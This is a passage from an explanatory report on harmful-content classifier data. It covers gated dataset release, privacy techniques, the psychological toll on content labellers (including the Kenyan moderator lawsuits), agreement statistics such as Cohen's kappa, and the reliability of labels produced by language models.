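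**Gated release** means sharing data only with people who identify themselves and accept conditions. Lin and colleagues planned a request form for ToxicChat, partly because attackers could search the dataset for messages that get past classifiers. Zhao and colleagues printed one jailbreak prompt in full and share the others only with people who give a safety-research reason. Yan and colleagues prohibit commercial use of ShareChat and any attempt to identify its users.

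Such conditions deter careless users more than determined ones, because nobody can supervise what people do with a file after they download it. They also limit the data some developers can use. A company building a commercial guard model can't train on ShareChat, and a researcher who uses the openly available version of the latest WildChat doesn't get the toxic conversations. Either may fall back on generated examples or older social media data.

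**Aggregate analysis** lets a company learn what users do without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This works well for common topics, but it can miss rare harms. A harm found in 0.01% of conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, and a rule that hides groups smaller than 50 would hide it. Companies also can't train a classifier on aggregates, because it needs labelled individual texts.

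Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one text can affect the model, has a similar weakness. Losing the influence of one safe message among a million matters little, but the limit makes threatening hate harder to learn when there are only 40 examples, because the model needs to learn a lot from each one.

**Synthetic text** protects real users best, but in OpenAI's 2022 tests it helped the classifier far less than production text did. It can also contain private material. Developers often show the generator real messages to imitate, as OpenAI did for its rarest subcategories, and the generator can copy a name or an unusual story into its output. Synthetic text therefore needs the same checks for personal details as the original messages.

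A developer who trains entirely on generated text still has to test the classifier on real messages. Nobody has to read those messages to set a threshold, because software can score a random sample, record only the scores and delete the text the same day. But people have to read at least some of the flagged messages to find out whether the flags are right.

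## Labelling rare and disturbing text

In most projects, people read the flagged messages and decide which are really harmful. How a developer selects texts determines how much disturbing material these labellers see in a day. Because harmful texts are rare, it is also hard to tell whether they are being labelled well, since two careless labellers who mark everything safe will always agree.

### How sampling sets exposure

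When Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling at OpenAI, labellers saw about 34 undesired texts per 1,000 in the random sample and about 405 per 1,000 with active learning. At one text a minute, a labeller would see an undesired text about every half hour with random sampling and every two and a half minutes with active learning. About 255 of the 405 were sexual, and many of those were probably ordinary erotica. But the worst material also became more common, with sexual texts involving minors rising from about 2 per 1,000 to 24.

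A developer who needs 1,000 undesired texts of any kind exposes labellers to 1,000 of them with either random sampling or active learning, but with active learning they make up about 12 times as large a share of what labellers read. For a single rare category, active learning reduces the number of undesired texts labellers read. Finding 100 self-harm texts by random sampling takes about 111,000 labels, and about 3,800 of the labelled texts will be undesired in some way. With active learning it takes about 5,400 labels, and about 2,200 of the labelled texts will be undesired.

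To lower the undesired share of a queue from 40% to 10% by mixing in random traffic, a team would have to label about 4,600 extra texts for every 1,000 selected ones. Splitting the queue among four people who spend the rest of the day on other work needs no extra labels. Each person then sees about 100 undesired texts instead of 405, but four people are exposed instead of one.

### Evidence of psychological harm

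Most research covers content moderators, who see images and videos as well as text. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

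The researchers also compared 19 US moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing content. This time trained interviewers also assessed everyone. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Like other screening tests, such questionnaires flag many people who don't have the condition. Probable depression was also common in the comparison group, at 31% against the moderators' 42%, so moderation work can't explain all of the moderators' rate. In the interviews, the moderators still had much more severe PTSD symptoms and more current mood disorders than the comparison group.

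It is less clear whether more exposure does more harm. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 to 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Those who saw it weekly or monthly were no more distressed than those who saw it rarely. But the survey asked about content that moderators found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing.

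In the international sample, by contrast, Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure per day did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression. Their analysis controlled for distress about intrusive memories of the content. Exposure likely leads to illness through such memories, so controlling for this distress could hide a real effect. Active learning changes how densely the same number of texts arrives, and neither study varied this.

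People who write harmful examples may face a further strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful content, have to think up harmful material themselves, document the result and repeat the process.

### Kenyan workers and the court cases

In January 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers had labelled tens of thousands of lines of disturbing text for OpenAI. Their employer, the San Francisco outsourcing firm Sama, paid them between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped build a tool that tags problematic content.

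Workers told TIME that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the figure was 70 and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. The workers described counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, but Sama said workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

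Five months earlier, Markov and colleagues had written that counsellors vetted all of OpenAI's labellers, and that the labellers knew the risks before agreeing to the work and could leave at any time. They don't name a vendor, so they may not be describing the Kenyan team. Labellers also can't make much use of a right to counselling if their quotas leave no time for it.

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT were campaigning together in Nairobi by October 2023. The main lawsuits concern Facebook. About 185 former moderators sued Meta and Sama in 2023, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta there, despite the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction. According to a report filed in the case, a doctor diagnosed PTSD in all 144 of the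 moderators who volunteered for assessment. That is far above the one in 19 that interviewers found in the United States, but people who sue over trauma and volunteer for assessment are more likely than other moderators to have PTSD.

Meta replied that it requires its contractors to provide counselling and round-the-clock support, that they pay more than the local industry standard, and that reviewers can blur images or view them in black and white. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a later suit for 120 million shillings, or about $930,000, per person. One plaintiff accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply. The dispute was still ongoing in November 2026, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

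Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar case brought by US moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Spence and DeMarco also mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to work.

Working standards remain mostly voluntary. Markov and colleagues say OpenAI tries to follow the nonprofit Partnership on AI's 2021 guidance on sourcing data labour. In 2025 the union federation UNI Global called for limits on daily exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas, and mental health support that continues after people leave the job.

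### What protections achieve

Blurring is one of the best-tested protections for labellers, but the strongest experiment found no benefit. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 online workers to judge 32 mostly disturbing images in normal, blurred or greyscale form. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly. Participants who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. In a second experiment, participants chose the format, and 70% preferred unmodified images. Those who chose blurring or greyscale were no less anxious afterward than the rest.

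An earlier study of working moderators found that greyscale improved positive mood and blurring worsened it. All the participants saw normal images before the altered ones, so their expectations may have influenced the result. Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this by assigning participants randomly, but a session of about 35 minutes can't show what happens over months.

Software can soften disturbing text, whereas blurring would make it unreadable. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) hid the targets of hateful comments and paraphrased the offensive words, and one group could click to see the originals. Participants were no less tired or upset with the softened text, but with 80 people split into four groups of about 20, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group. In interviews, participants still described the tool as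 a useful buffer.

The participants also rated the softened comments as less severe. If a team asked labellers to grade the severity of softened comments, its training data would contain grades for the paraphrases instead of the originals.

Calming breaks have produced mixed results. Park and colleagues cite one study in which pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

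The evidence for counselling is also limited. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but not significantly less general distress. Distressed people are more likely to seek help, which would make any service look less effective in a one-time survey. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so a service that reports nothing to managers is a reasonable minimum.

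Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily exposure, although they found no effect of hours in their own data. Spence and DeMarco's comparison of daily and weekly exposure gives some support for rotating people out of the dense queue for days at a time. None of these studies tested such a limit, but it is still a sensible precaution because it is easy to adopt and, unlike blurring or paraphrasing, leaves the text as users wrote it.

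### Why agreement figures mislead

Developers usually check labels by having two people label the same texts and reporting how often they agree. Mishra and colleagues did this with 1,050 pairs of prompts and chatbot responses. The two labellers agreed on 92.6% of them. The first marked 161 as harmful and the second marked 103, and from these totals the whole table follows:

| | Second: harmful | Second: safe | Total |
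|---|---|---|---|
| First: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 879 pairs that both labellers marked safe. They both marked 93 pairs harmful, which is only 54% of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked harmful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept the same totals but chose items at random. Write A for the observed agreement and C for the chance agreement. Then

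kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The first labeller marked 15.3% of pairs as harmful and the second 9.8%, so by chance both would mark a pair harmful 1.5% of the time (0.153 × 0.098) and safe 76.4% of the time (0.847 × 0.902). Chance agreement, C, is therefore 77.9%, and kappa is (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or 0.66. This means the labellers achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

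Mishra and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted version, PABAK, of 0.85. With two labels, PABAK always sets chance agreement at 50%, so its formula reduces to 2A − 1, where A is the raw agreement. PABAK therefore only rescales raw agreement and hides the same problem.

Kappa has a weakness of its own, because it changes with prevalence even if the labellers don't. Suppose two people each recognise 90% of harmful texts and wrongly mark 1% of safe ones, and that they make their mistakes independently:

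| Prevalence | Raw agreement | PABAK | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.96 | 0.07 |

As harm becomes rarer, raw agreement rises while the harmful labels become less reliable. At 0.1% prevalence, 92% of the texts that each annotator marks harmful are safe, the same share as for the classifier in the first worked example. The low kappa correctly indicates that those labels are unreliable, but it doesn't mean that these annotators are worse at labelling than a pair who scored 0.80 on an enriched sample.

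The sample that Mishra and colleagues used for this check was enriched with harmful pairs. The language model that labelled their full corpus marked 15.5% of the sample as harmful, compared with 3.66% of the whole corpus. Kappa could well be lower than 0.66 on a random sample of the corpus.

Tonneau and colleagues report that all three HateDay annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets. But only 0.7% of tweets were hateful on average, so the annotators could have disagreed about every hateful tweet and still reached that figure. They had trained on posts from existing hate-speech datasets until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two people. However, hate is far more common in those datasets than in random tweets. Publishing the full table of counts, as above, would let readers see how often the annotators agreed about hateful tweets.

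### Auditing the labels

OpenAI's auditors check ten texts per category that labellers marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. They use the first ten to find safe texts that labellers marked by mistake, and the second ten to get an idea of what labellers missed. The team then calculates F1, taking the auditors' labels as correct.

Suppose auditors uphold eight of the first ten labels. In the second ten, they find nine undesired texts, six of which the labellers had marked. That makes 14 correct marks, two false ones and three misses, so F1 is 28/33, or 85%. Each category gets its own score, so the team can see, for example, that labellers understand the violence category but need retraining on harassment.

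With only ten texts, labellers who are right about eight could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, so only repeated audits can show whether a category has a labelling problem. The second ten also can't reveal a harmful text that both the labellers and the model missed. The score is useful for comparing categories or tracking one over time, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in the whole dataset.

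Markov and colleagues also use models to look for wrong labels. They split the training set in two, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. They flag any text whose existing label doesn't match the model's prediction. Auditors check a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% are mislabelled, people relabel every flagged text. This method finds isolated errors better than consistent ones, since a mistake that labellers make throughout the dataset will appear in both halves and both models will learn it.

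### Whose judgement counts

Audits count disagreement with the auditor as error, which is sometimes fair. In the table above, though, the first labeller marked 68 pairs as harmful that the second marked safe, and the reverse happened only ten times. Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain this difference. The two labellers probably had different ideas of how far a response must go before it counts as complying with a malicious request.

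To handle such differences, Tonneau and colleagues told HateDay's 36 annotators to follow long, strict written guidelines whatever their own opinions, and then took a majority vote. For languages spoken in many parts of the world, the team chose annotators of varied origins. Strict rules suit a company that must apply one policy to everyone, and other people can check the labels against them. They also leave the deciding judgement to whoever writes them. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they designed OpenAI's categories around data from a largely American context.

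Labels vary with people's backgrounds, and background knowledge can lead people to see more harm in one text and less in another. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem, who found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Agreement was only 14%, mostly because the crowd workers saw no hate where Waseem did. In the work on African American English described earlier, labellers marked fewer tweets as abusive when prompted to think about the writer's dialect.

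A majority vote tends to discard the minority's judgement. Suppose 20% of possible labellers would recognise a comment as a slur, perhaps because it targets their own community. A panel of three drawn at random will call it hateful about 10% of the time, and a panel of 11 only about 1% of the time. Adding labellers to each panel makes the slur more likely to be missed unless the developer also changes how the votes are counted.

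The alternative is to keep every labeller's answer and train the classifier to predict how the answers are distributed. Markov and colleagues report that Davani and colleagues did this in 2021, and that their models matched or beat those trained on majority labels and also predicted which texts people would disagree about. A score of 0.2 could then mean that one person in five would object to the text. An operator still has to decide whether to remove a text that one in five people object to, and whether some people's objections should count for more.

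The choice depends on the policy. Whether a message asks for a nerve agent recipe is mostly a question of fact, so disagreement usually means that an annotator lacked expertise. Judgments about whether a joke demeans a religion depend much more on the reader. For policies of that kind, developers should at least store the individual labels, because nobody can recover them from a majority vote later.

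### Labels made by language models

Language models now do much of this labelling. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested Google's PaLM 2, now several generations old, on 50,000 comments. With its best instructions, the model matched human verdicts on 90% of comments for harassment, 91% for hate speech and for violent extremism, and almost 99% for election misinformation. Half of the comments in each test broke the policy, far more than in ordinary traffic.

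Some of the mismatches between the model and the human raters were the raters' mistakes. Researchers reviewed 400 of the mismatches and sided with the model on 49% of the hate-speech cases and with the original rater on 43%. For violent extremism, they sided with the model on 34% and with the rater on 50%. They lacked the context to decide the remaining cases, and they were not trained raters.

Mishra and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label their corpus. On the pairs they checked, the model agreed with the first labeller 95.4% of the time (kappa 0.83), more closely than the second labeller did. But the second labeller accepted only 94 of the model's 163 harmful labels. Using the model to label the remaining 40,000 or so pairs therefore largely extended the first labeller's reading of the rules to the whole dataset.

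**How much a model reduces labellers' exposure to harmful text depends on which work it takes over.** Each of the two labellers read 1,050 pairs instead of 41,944, which meant roughly 100 to 160 harmful responses instead of about 1,500. Using a model only to remove safe texts spares people very little harmful text. In a pilot on a live queue at Google, where about 10% of user reports were justified, Thomas and colleagues estimated that a model could remove 41.5% of items while keeping 95% of the violations. Of every 1,000 items, people would still read 585, including 95 of the 100 violations, so the harmful share of what they read would rise from 10% to 16%.

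To spare people the worst texts, a model has to decide clear violations by itself. On the test set, where half the comments were violations, PaLM 2 could decide 61% of hate speech by itself with a precision of 95%. This implies that it would also flag about 3% of acceptable comments. In a queue where 10% of comments are hateful, its precision would fall to about 69%, so nearly a third of the comments it flagged would be acceptable. Thomas and colleagues suggest that such a system may improve raters' wellbeing, but they did not measure it.

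If three people each mislabel 10% of texts independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Labelling each text three times with the same model reduces errors much less, because the model will usually make the same mistake each time. A classifier trained on those labels can then learn the mistake as if it were part of the policy.

Errors in human labels can also spread to the model's labels. Thomas and colleagues gave PaLM 2 five labelled examples similar to each comment. When they reversed one of the five labels, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points, depending on the policy. A developer who draws such examples from an existing dataset can therefore pass that dataset's errors on to new labels.

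These mistakes are hardest to notice when the same model labels both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by copying the model's errors, which could have inflated the scores of the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues compared. People could prevent this by labelling the test set themselves, without labelling the training set. The test set in that corpus has 6,998 pairs, and a person who read them all would see about 250 harmful responses.
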